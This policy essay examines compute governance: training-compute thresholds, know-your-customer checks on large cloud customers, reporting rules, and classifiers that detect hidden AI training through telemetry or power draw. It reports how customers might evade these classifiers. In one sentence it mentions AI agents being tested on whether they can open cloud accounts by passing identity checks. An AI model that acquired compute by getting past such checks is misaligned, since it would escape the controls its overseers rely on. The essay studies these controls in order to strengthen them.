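758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That total is just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the old American one. In 8-bit arithmetic it could be about twice as high, which would exceed the European threshold. The year's rental would cost around $13 million to $20 million. So a capacity limit that is tiny compared with Anthropic's contracts would still allow a serious training run by a customer willing to wait.

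### More efficient training

A threshold can miss a capable model by a wide margin, as happened with V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with the same speed on these calculations. V3 activates about 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as the leading American models of the time.

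DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, well above what the Remote Access Rule now allows without a licence. But 758 of those chips, about as many as the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP allows, could in principle have supplied the same chip-hours in about five months. By that standard, the threshold is not obviously too low for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad.

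These gains are the main reason to doubt that any fixed FLOP threshold will keep covering the models that matter. Training compute has also become a less reliable indicator of ability among the leading models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than OpenAI's earlier and less capable GPT-4.5.

Egan and Heim expected something like this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. The threshold might need to be lower if training became more efficient, or might be raised if society got better at handling the risks. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, and BIS said in its 2024 proposal that it would update the technical conditions as the technology advanced.

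Revising the threshold periodically is sensible, but it leaves open whether to raise or lower it. Frontier training runs have grown quickly while training has become more efficient. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. A regulator that wants to watch only the newest and most capable models should raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. A regulator concerned about a particular dangerous ability should lower it each year as training a model with that ability takes less compute, until the duty covers too many customers for anyone to read the reports. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and I would put more weight on the first because compute is better suited to it.

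Egan and Heim accept this limitation and leave dangerous models that need little compute to other safeguards. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological data to try to cover some of these models. A developer could tell whether the lower threshold applied to its model, but a compute provider could not, because it does not normally see its customers' training data.

### Computing after training

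Developers now use a good deal of compute to improve a model after its initial training, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards it for good answers. This stage can still take much less compute than the initial training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took about 147,000 chip-hours. That was 5% of what V3 had taken, and it cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. A cumulative threshold that treated this work as a separate job would not have applied to it.

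One fix is to count the computing power used at every stage towards one total. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This works if one developer does everything and keeps good records. It works less well for a cloud provider, which sees only the small final job if the developer trained the model on another cloud or started from one that someone else published.

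Running a model takes compute too, and a model can often give better answers if it computes for longer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. Cumulative training thresholds exclude the compute used to run models by design, and Egan and Heim put it outside the scope of their proposal.

A capacity threshold automatically covers running models as well as training them. BIS cites both uses of advanced models as reasons for the Remote Access Rule. Even a customer at the limit could generate a large volume of output. A model like V3 needs roughly 74 billion operations to produce a token, at two per active parameter. At a modest 10% utilisation, 758 H100s could produce about a million tokens per second, enough for some 20,000 copies of the model working in parallel at 50 tokens per second each. If the worry is what a restricted-country company or a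 criminal group does with a finished model, a threshold that counts only training would miss most of that activity.

### Harmless heavy users

A capacity threshold also catches companies that rent many chips for routine purposes. BIS exempts one such use, commercial recommender systems, which decide which product or video to show next. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes, however, that the use must be reported and that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. According to WilmerHale, the system must also be used exclusively for recommendations.

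That last condition could be hard to meet, because a company that treats its chips as one shared pool, as Anthropic does, cannot easily promise that a particular group of them will only ever rank videos. The provider would also have to find out what the customer is doing to apply the exemption, and counting chips was appealing partly because it avoided that. A list of exempt uses would need constant additions, since drug companies, weather services and film studios can make the same complaint as online shops.

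Second-stage tests avoid some of this by using the threshold to trigger a few questions, whose answers determine whether heavier duties follow. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, a company would have notified the agency of a relevant activity, then had 30 days to answer more detailed questions. The AI Act lets a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below that figure on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies, including any that might have a very capable model.

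The harm from a false alarm depends on which duty the threshold triggers. A customer that has to show who owns it and describe its project spends an afternoon doing so, and has probably already prepared most of the documents for its bank. If it needs an export licence instead, it may lose the capacity. A government can therefore set a low capacity threshold for identification, even one near 758 H100s, but it should require more evidence about the customer or its use of the capacity before blocking a sale at that threshold.

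## Checking who the customer is

An order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team, and Egan and Heim point out that the team may already investigate whether the customer can pay. A front company with a rich backer could pass that test, so a know-your-customer check also has to establish who is behind the company and what they want the computing power for.

### The steps of a check

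The provider first collects the customer's identifying details. For a company, these are its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. Ordinary cloud accounts require much less. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule for cloud companies proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, reports that providers have no uniform set of questions and normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

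Next, the provider verifies what the customer has told it. It can examine documents, such as a certificate of incorporation and a director's passport, or consult other sources, such as a company register or credit agency. It needs to know that the company exists and that the person placing the order is authorized to act for it. A register can usually confirm only that the company exists.

The provider then traces the beneficial owners. Under a common legal test, these are the individuals who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. There may be several companies between an owner and the customer, so the provider has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches people. Percentages multiply along the chain, so someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer indirectly owns 20% of the customer.

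The provider also asks what the customer will use the chips for, and can compare the answer with the order. A large training run needs many chips on one fast network, while a company that only serves a finished model can often spread the work over smaller groups of chips.

Screening means comparing the names of the company, its owners and its managers with government lists. The main US lists are the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive US technology, and the Treasury's list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. Name matching can miss a listed company that acts through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) estimates that the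 rule raised the number of restricted companies from over 3,000 to well into the tens of thousands.

The Affiliates Rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If three listed companies held 20%, 20% and 15% of a customer, their total of 55% would be enough, though none would reach 25% alone. An exporter that cannot determine who owns a customer must resolve the question or apply for a licence, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 2025 under a trade truce with China. The rule applies to exports of goods, software and technology, which BIS had long treated as separate from renting out computing power. A cloud provider could still use the same ownership test.

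The provider uses these facts to grade the customer's risk. It may have no further questions for a university that has rented chips for years, but it needs to ask many of a new company with unexplained funding. The provider repeats the check when the customer's owners change, when the customer orders much more capacity, or when its use of the chips no longer fits its stated purpose. If the provider still cannot tell who the customer is, it can restrict the account, refuse the order or report the customer to the government.

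### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only to the largest users, those whose projects exceed their proposed FLOP threshold. They expect these customers to use a few big providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which could afford the compliance staff. They leave open whether to include hardware suppliers and companies that run their own chips.

They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier training run needs or clearly enough for one. For customers that buy capacity gradually, they suggest warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

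A provider might collect details about each beneficial owner and key manager, including any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The customer would describe its purpose in general terms and give details of anyone to whom it sublets the capacity. The provider would check this information against government registers, watch for changes in use, and keep records of the sales it made and those it refused.

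Providers would report large customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include a place on a restricted list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need. Unclear funding is a good reason to ask more questions. But the suggested signs of foreign ties include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which could flag many ordinary scientists. And as long as training runs keep growing, the size indicator will flag every company that tries to build the next leading model. This could give the government early warning of new models, but the size of a request is poor evidence that the customer is dangerous.

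The government would need a new unit in the Commerce Department to set the threshold, write the profiles and enforce the rules. It could make spot checks, fine providers, reward whistleblowers and order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim worry that the unit would know less about AI than the companies it regulated and might come to depend on them, so they want it to draw on outside researchers and on governments with more experience. They also want BIS to require a licence before a provider supplies computing power above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List. They do not propose this for all Chinese companies, so the Remote Access Rule goes further by covering companies from restricted countries whether or not they are on a list.

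Supporters of controls on rented access prefer them to controls on chip sales because a provider can cut a customer off and can set a precise limit for each one. For example, a provider could let a Chinese university run small experiments but refuse it enough capacity for a frontier model, then change the limit the next month if relations with China got better or worse.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips, which an exporter cannot do after shipping them, but it cannot recall a model that the customer has trained and downloaded. This finer control is therefore most useful if the provider identifies the customer before training starts. It is of little use if the provider has the wrong name on file, since a precise limit on one company does not restrict a second company with the same owner.

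The check is also meant to stop AI systems from opening accounts for themselves, and evaluators now test whether AI agents can pass such identity checks.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

American proposals for checking cloud customers began as a response to computer crime. Foreign hackers were renting servers from American companies, using them for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also authorised the department to restrict accounts for foreign persons or countries linked to such attacks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for rules that would also require providers to make their foreign resellers check customers, and to report foreign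 customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders. Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) compares these programmes to those American financial institutions must run. A provider would collect each foreign customer's and foreign beneficial owner's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses they used to access the account. It could choose its own verification methods, provided they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

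The Bureau of Industry and Security left national identification numbers out of its proposal because it considered them unnecessary and unduly burdensome to verify. The proposed check is therefore lighter than the one Egan and Heim suggested, but it covers far more people because it has no minimum size and applies even to free trials. This broad coverage suits the proposal's original purpose, since a hacker may need only one small server, but it has little to do with finding large AI developers.

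Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. They would require customers to tell them about new beneficial owners, and would periodically check that the information was still accurate. Each year they would certify to Commerce that the programme was up to date, and disclose how many foreign customers they had been unable to verify and when they would close those accounts if verification kept failing. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from most of these requirements, but not from the duty to report AI training.

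Under the proposal, an American reseller would count as a provider and have the full duty to identify its customers. A foreign reseller would need an identification programme that met the same standards, and its American provider would have to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a failing programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would therefore know how its foreign resellers checked their customers, but it would not automatically receive the customers' names.

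If a reseller's foreign customer trained a sufficiently large model, the reseller would have 15 days to report the training to the provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A provider would report such training by its own foreign customers directly to Commerce within 15 days. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the trained model from theft. Commerce left the definition of a large model to a later rule, but Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

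"Knowledge" in the proposal includes awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large enough model. It is sensible to include such deals because AI investments often take this form, and an ordinary search for paying customers could miss them.

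Commerce had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it apparently remained a proposal in late 2026. Biden's order was the basis for the duties on foreign resellers and training reports. The basic identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which survived, so Commerce could still finalise them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Rule's main requirement for customer information applies to hardware suppliers, who must ask about the customers of foreign data centres. The rule therefore does not replace the proposed checks.

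Even if finalised, the 2024 proposal would have missed most of the US AI industry. Providers would not have had to apply the rest of the identification programme once they established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, and the training reports would have covered only foreign persons.

### California's attempt to cover domestic customers

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Most of the bill concerned AI developers, but one section would have required anyone who operated a large computing cluster to identify every customer that used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

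Under the bill, the operator would have recorded the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assessed whether the customer intended to train a model the bill covered. It would have repeated the check each time a customer came back for the same amount of computing power. The operator would also have kept records for seven years, given them to the state's attorney general on request, and been able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The bill did not require the operator to trace the customer's owners, which suggests that the drafters cared more about which model a customer was training than about who owned the customer.

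The thresholds were high, matching those in Biden's order for both models and clusters, and a covered model generally also had to cost over $100 million to train. Many specialist clouds would have had no duty under the bill. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models but did not single out the duty on cluster operators. California's 2025 frontier AI law still omits that duty and places its duties on developers instead.

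### An order for 2,000 GPUs

Suppose a company formed in Delaware two months ago wants to rent 2,000 H100s for a year. Its parent is a holding company in Singapore. The Delaware company places the order with a reseller, which rents its chips from a large American cloud provider. At $2 to $3 an hour per chip, the contract is worth about $35 million to $53 million. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the year.

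The reseller carries out the full procedure:

| Step | What the reseller learns | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity | The company has one director and an address it shares with many others | The cloud provider may have only the reseller's name |
| Verify it | The company exists and the director's passport is genuine | The director may be acting for somebody else |
| Trace the owners | The founder holds 40% of the parent, and three investment funds hold 20% each | No fund reaches 25%, though together they hold a majority |
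| Ask the intended use | The company wants to train a model for drug discovery | The reseller cannot confirm this before the chips are running |
| Screen the names | Nothing matches | A company this new is unlikely to be on a list, and the funds' investors are unknown |
| Grade the risk | High, because the company is new, the order is large and the money is hard to trace | The reseller loses a valuable sale if it is strict |
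| Repeat the check | One fund buys out the other two after six months | The reseller may not hear of it until its next review |
| Refuse or escalate | The company will not name the funds' investors, so the reseller turns it down | The company can try another reseller |

The ownership step is the weakest. Under the 25% test, the founder is the only clear owner, and the reseller has to look for evidence of control to find anyone else. If one investor were secretly behind all three funds, that person would hold 60% of the parent, but the reseller could discover this only by finding out who invests in the funds. Company registers help little, and Delaware's does not list shareholders. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to report their owners, which started in 2024, would make it easier to identify who owns shell companies. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies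 formed in the United States, and a cloud company would have had no right to search the reports anyway.

The 2024 proposal has a worse problem if the facts change slightly. If the founder were an American citizen and none of the funds' investors controlled the company, the customer and its only beneficial owner would both be US persons. The account would then be exempt from the rest of the identification programme, even though foreign funds owned 60% of the parent. The 50% test in the Affiliates Rule would catch the funds if listed companies owned them, but not merely because they were foreign. A rule about restricted-country companies would also depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The parent's registration in Singapore does not settle that, since its managers may work elsewhere.

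This customer's 2,000 H100s would exceed the threshold Egan and Heim had in mind, around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after about ten months. They would take about four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a training report under Biden's executive order or a customer check under SB 1047, so the customer would never reach it. The American government would therefore probably not have learned of this customer through either rule, even if the reseller had carried out its checks perfectly.

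The reseller's check would still be useful, because an investigator could follow up the founder's name, the passport, the three funds and the bank account it recorded. A dishonest customer would have to recruit a false director or forge papers, and either would leave evidence. Such a check will stop careless buyers and slow down determined ones. The largest improvement would be to make resellers pass their file on each large customer to the cloud provider, which can compare it with files from other resellers and has less to lose from refusing a single order.

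### What it costs and whom it exposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a provider would need about 20 minutes to check each new account, at a cost of $39. It put the total cost of the proposal to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies resell cloud capacity. It assumed 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one, nearly all of them telecommunications resellers that may never have sold cloud capacity. It also assumed each company would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks too low for the largest cloud providers.

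Twenty minutes would not be enough to trace the owners in the example above. But even two full weeks of a lawyer's time, at the department's rate of $157 an hour, would cost $12,560, which is less than 0.04% of the cheapest version of the contract. For a student who rents one GPU for an evening, a $39 check would cost more than the computing. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every customer, but not to checking large ones.

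The same is largely true of privacy. Egan and Heim point out that a company renting 2,000 GPUs has usually given its bank most of the same information. But under the 2024 proposal, if a foreign journalist rented a small server, the provider would have recorded their payment details and every internet address used to manage it. Commerce would have required providers to limit access to these records and protect them, for example with encryption, but not collecting the data would avoid the risk of losing it. Egan and Heim suggest a light check for all cloud customers and a full one above the threshold. That would reduce the problem, especially if the light check required less detailed records.

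Large customers worry instead that a statement of purpose could reveal their plans to a cloud company that also develops AI models. A statement as general as "training a language model" reveals little that the order does not. The risk grows if the government asks for details such as those in the 2024 training report, which the customer could more safely send directly to the government.

Sharing information between providers is probably the best answer to a customer that splits an order among several sellers, since each seller sees only a small part of it. But competitors that exchange customer lists may breach antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that American antitrust authorities have accepted well-designed arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats, and recommend similar guidance for compute. They also suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets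 two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The method works only if both companies have recorded a customer under the same identifier, so it would not connect two shell companies whose common owner neither provider had found.

### Customers who go elsewhere

Companies that commented on the 2021 order warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim think a purely American scheme would work at first, because American companies dominate the market, but that customers who valued privacy would gradually move to places with lighter rules. They propose that the United States agree on common standards with allies such as the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to cooperate.

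How many customers would leave depends on what the check requires of them. An honest company has little reason to move a $35 million project abroad to avoid showing its ownership records, particularly if the new provider would also check whether it can pay. A customer that expects to fail the check has a strong reason to move. The American provider then loses the sale, which is partly the purpose of the check, but the customer may train its model where no American regulator can see it.

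The 2024 proposal did not treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers. Commenters had argued that covering them would exceed the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller, but one that rented out its own chips could apparently have served foreign customers without these identity checks. Some customers could therefore have avoided the checks by switching from an American provider to one of its foreign subsidiaries.

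### The record of the banks

Banks have checked their customers for decades, with discouraging results. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. This does not count crimes that the checks deterred, which nobody can measure well. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

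*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) is the best direct test of identity checks. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in places with a reputation as tax havens did better than those in rich countries, where enforcement was often weaker. These firms are not banks or cloud companies, but they create the sort of shell company whose owners a cloud provider would have to identify. The experiment therefore also shows that a certificate of incorporation is weak evidence of who is behind a company.

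The history of American banks suggests that enforcement matters more than the wording of the rule. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers adapted by splitting deposits into amounts below the $10,000 that triggered a report, which Congress later made a crime. A customer could similarly divide a computing project among several accounts, though this is harder than splitting cash because a large training run works best on one closely connected cluster.

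Compute providers have some advantages over banks. A bank must find a few criminals among millions of customers and a huge number of payments, while a provider that checks only orders as large as the one above may have a few hundred to examine. The provider can meet the directors, visit the office and ask for audited accounts. The customer also needs the provider's chips for months, which leaves time to correct a mistake. But the most worrying customer may be a front for a foreign government, with more money and better documents than most money launderers. A single failure could also matter more, because one missed customer might train a dangerous model, while one missed payment is usually a small part of a large crime.

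For these reasons, the low seizure rate in banking is weak evidence that checks on large compute customers would fail. The shell company experiment is more worrying, because some firms failed at the simplest step, when they only had to ask for a document. A regulator could repeat that experiment cheaply by sending compute providers and resellers large orders from invented companies, then fining any that accepted the orders without asking who owned the companies.

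## Recording, reporting and verifying what the customer does

Once the 2,000 H100s in the example above are running, the provider can compare the customer's stated purpose with its own usage data.

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They treat reporting to the government separately, because a provider could keep a record for years and hand it over only in response to a warrant.

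As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. It guards the building, updates the chips' built-in software and isolates customers' machines from one another, while customers handle security for their own staff and accounts. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not government-backed hackers, so they suggest a higher security standard for data centres that can train the most advanced models. A theft would make much of the rest of the scheme ineffective, because the thief could run the model where no provider was watching.

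Cloud providers already keep usage records to bill customers, detect fraud and repair faults. A legal duty would mainly specify which records they must keep and for how long. Investigators could then use those records to trace a harmful model to the company that trained it.

Verification takes more work, because the verifier has to compare those records with what the customer has claimed. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Enforcement means limiting the customer's access or cutting it off. Heim and colleagues want to keep it separate from verification, because a fine may be a better response than restricting access when a provider finds a violation, and because a regulator may have grounds for a suspension that the provider never sees, such as police intelligence.

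### What usage data can reveal

A provider can convert a customer's chip-hours into operations by either assuming a utilisation rate or measuring it on the chips. Customers can hardly falsify the hours on their bill, so assuming the chips ran at full speed for those hours gives a reliable upper limit. Measuring utilisation gives a figure closer to the true one.

To work out whether the customer is training a model or running one, the provider needs other data:

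| Data | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated and hours billed | Whether a large training run was possible | Whether the chips were busy |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | What the job was for |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the job served outside users | Whether a job with little traffic was training or internal use |
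| Power draw | How hard the chips worked, and in what rhythm | The exact number of operations |
| Utilisation of chips and memory | A closer estimate of the operations | What data the customer used |

Training follows a regular pattern because the chips work in step. Each chip processes a batch of data and calculates how the model should change, and then all the chips exchange results before the next step. A model that serves users has a less regular pattern because it responds to requests as they arrive. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with drops towards 20–25% of full power that last only seconds, while the electricity demand from serving users varies at random.

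Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often collect this kind of data to improve their services. Providers do not normally read customers' code or training data, and without doing so they cannot tell a drug-discovery model from a chatbot of similar size, although they could tell either from video rendering.

Confidential computing might eventually fill part of this gap. It uses a protected area of the processor to prove that a particular program ran, without revealing the program's data. A developer could use this proof to show that it had run a required safety test. But Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such uses in commercial data centres.

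### How well classification works

Heim and colleagues reported that earlier academic classifiers had told AI workloads apart with about 95% accuracy. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the idea on newer hardware. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of NVIDIA chip, using up to eight chips together. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and mistook 3.1% of other work for training.

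Those error rates matter more when undeclared training is rare. Suppose a provider's customers declare 1,000 large jobs as something other than training, but 20 of them are training runs. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 20 training runs and 30 other jobs. Monitoring for longer should help, since the test judged 30 seconds at a time and a large run lasts for weeks. But an unusual job that looks like training for 30 seconds may well look like training for as long as it runs.

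Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work, and tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not seen. It was 92.2% accurate on average, but only 43–87% accurate against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked. Disguised training was easier to recognise when it ran across several chips (99.6% or better), because the chips still had to exchange results. Disguise also slows training down, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and a customer has to spread out the extra work to hide it.

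The classifier depends on readings that have not been falsified. A customer on an ordinary cloud machine does not control the software that collects them. But some large customers rent whole machines and install their own operating system, and the provider may then have to rely on network traffic and power use.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single H200 with a probe clamped around its supply cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the fourth disguise raised that figure to at least 98%, but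 this is weak evidence that the method would catch new disguises. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which would be expensive on a large cluster.

A meter on a whole data centre would be more practical than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects the rhythm of training steps, which occur about once a second. In five-minute observations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of observations. Repeating this test all day would produce about three false alarms, so the researchers also tested a whole day's data at once, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The day-long test detected at least 87% of training runs under the best disguise they found. In small-scale tests, a developer using that disguise needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

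These results are encouraging, but they all come from a simulation. The simulation assigned one job 90% of the AI workload's peak power, which is more realistic for a building with a single large tenant than for a shared cloud site. The meter also detects any job with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is training.

None of the three tests used a real cluster of thousands of chips. I would therefore use classification to choose which customers to question, but not which to cut off. Heim and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the customer declares what it intends to do with a large cluster, the provider checks the declaration automatically, and its staff follow up when the classifier's result is uncertain.

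*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Counting chips and hours would still work, which is a good reason to treat total compute as the main record and the type of work as supporting evidence.

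### A report the government could use

In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting procedure for developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters. Companies would have emailed reports to BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January (Federal Register, 2024). A company that planned in March to start a large training run in August would have reported it by 15 April, because the April report would have covered plans up to 15 October.

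BIS would then have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer a request for clarification. The questions would have covered the training, who owned and held the finished model, how the company protected the training and the model from attack, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

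The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, would have barred the government from publishing companies' answers unless the President determined that withholding them would harm national defence. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first, and estimated that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a small burden for companies that spend billions on chips.

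The quarterly reporting dates are the main flaw. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach BIS's threshold in about a month, so the training might have finished before the government heard of it. BIS could have fixed this by requiring a brief notice within a few days of any decision to start a large run.

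The proposal also would not have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use a cloud company's report to check what a customer said about a training run. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the proposal as a duty on cloud companies as well as developers, but a cloud company would have reported only its own cluster.

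A matching report from the provider could be short. It would name the customer and the data centre, and give the type and number of chips, the dates, the estimated operations and the utilisation used in the estimate. It would also include the customer's declared purpose and any sign that the declaration was wrong. It would be best for the provider to file the report when a customer signs a contract large enough for a reportable run, and to update it if the customer's use no longer matches its declaration. The report should go to the same office as the developer's, under the same confidentiality rules, so that officials can compare the two reports.

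Heim and colleagues suggest a narrower alternative, in which a provider reports only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would better protect honest customers' plans, but if a developer split a training run among several providers, the regulator would have no figures to add together. It seems a fair compromise to have providers give brief notice of every very large contract and add details only when they suspect a violation.

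BIS never put its procedure into regular use. It had sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order behind the proposal on the first day of his second term, according to Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the rescinded one. BIS appears to have issued neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal since.

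The federal government has since chosen a voluntary approach. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out licensing or advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CyberScoop reports that federal testers must follow confidentiality and cybersecurity rules. The government could learn a lot about a finished model from this access, but developers need not take part, and the government may not learn of a model until after it is trained.

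### What developers must report themselves

The European Union and three American states now place reporting duties on developers:

| Law | Regular duties | Deadline for serious incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it; document training compute and energy use | Without undue delay | Not required |
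| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; register with the state | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; register; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 |

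The European law is the most useful for checking compute, because the Commission can ask a developer to report how many operations it used in training. The American laws concentrate on safety practices and accidents, so a state may learn within days that a model has caused serious harm without having known how much compute its developer was using.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers say. Its law requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus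 five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois also tries to limit duplicate reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for the state to accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict as its own. A revived federal reporting requirement could therefore replace part of the state's, although the voluntary scheme of June 2026 would be a poor substitute.

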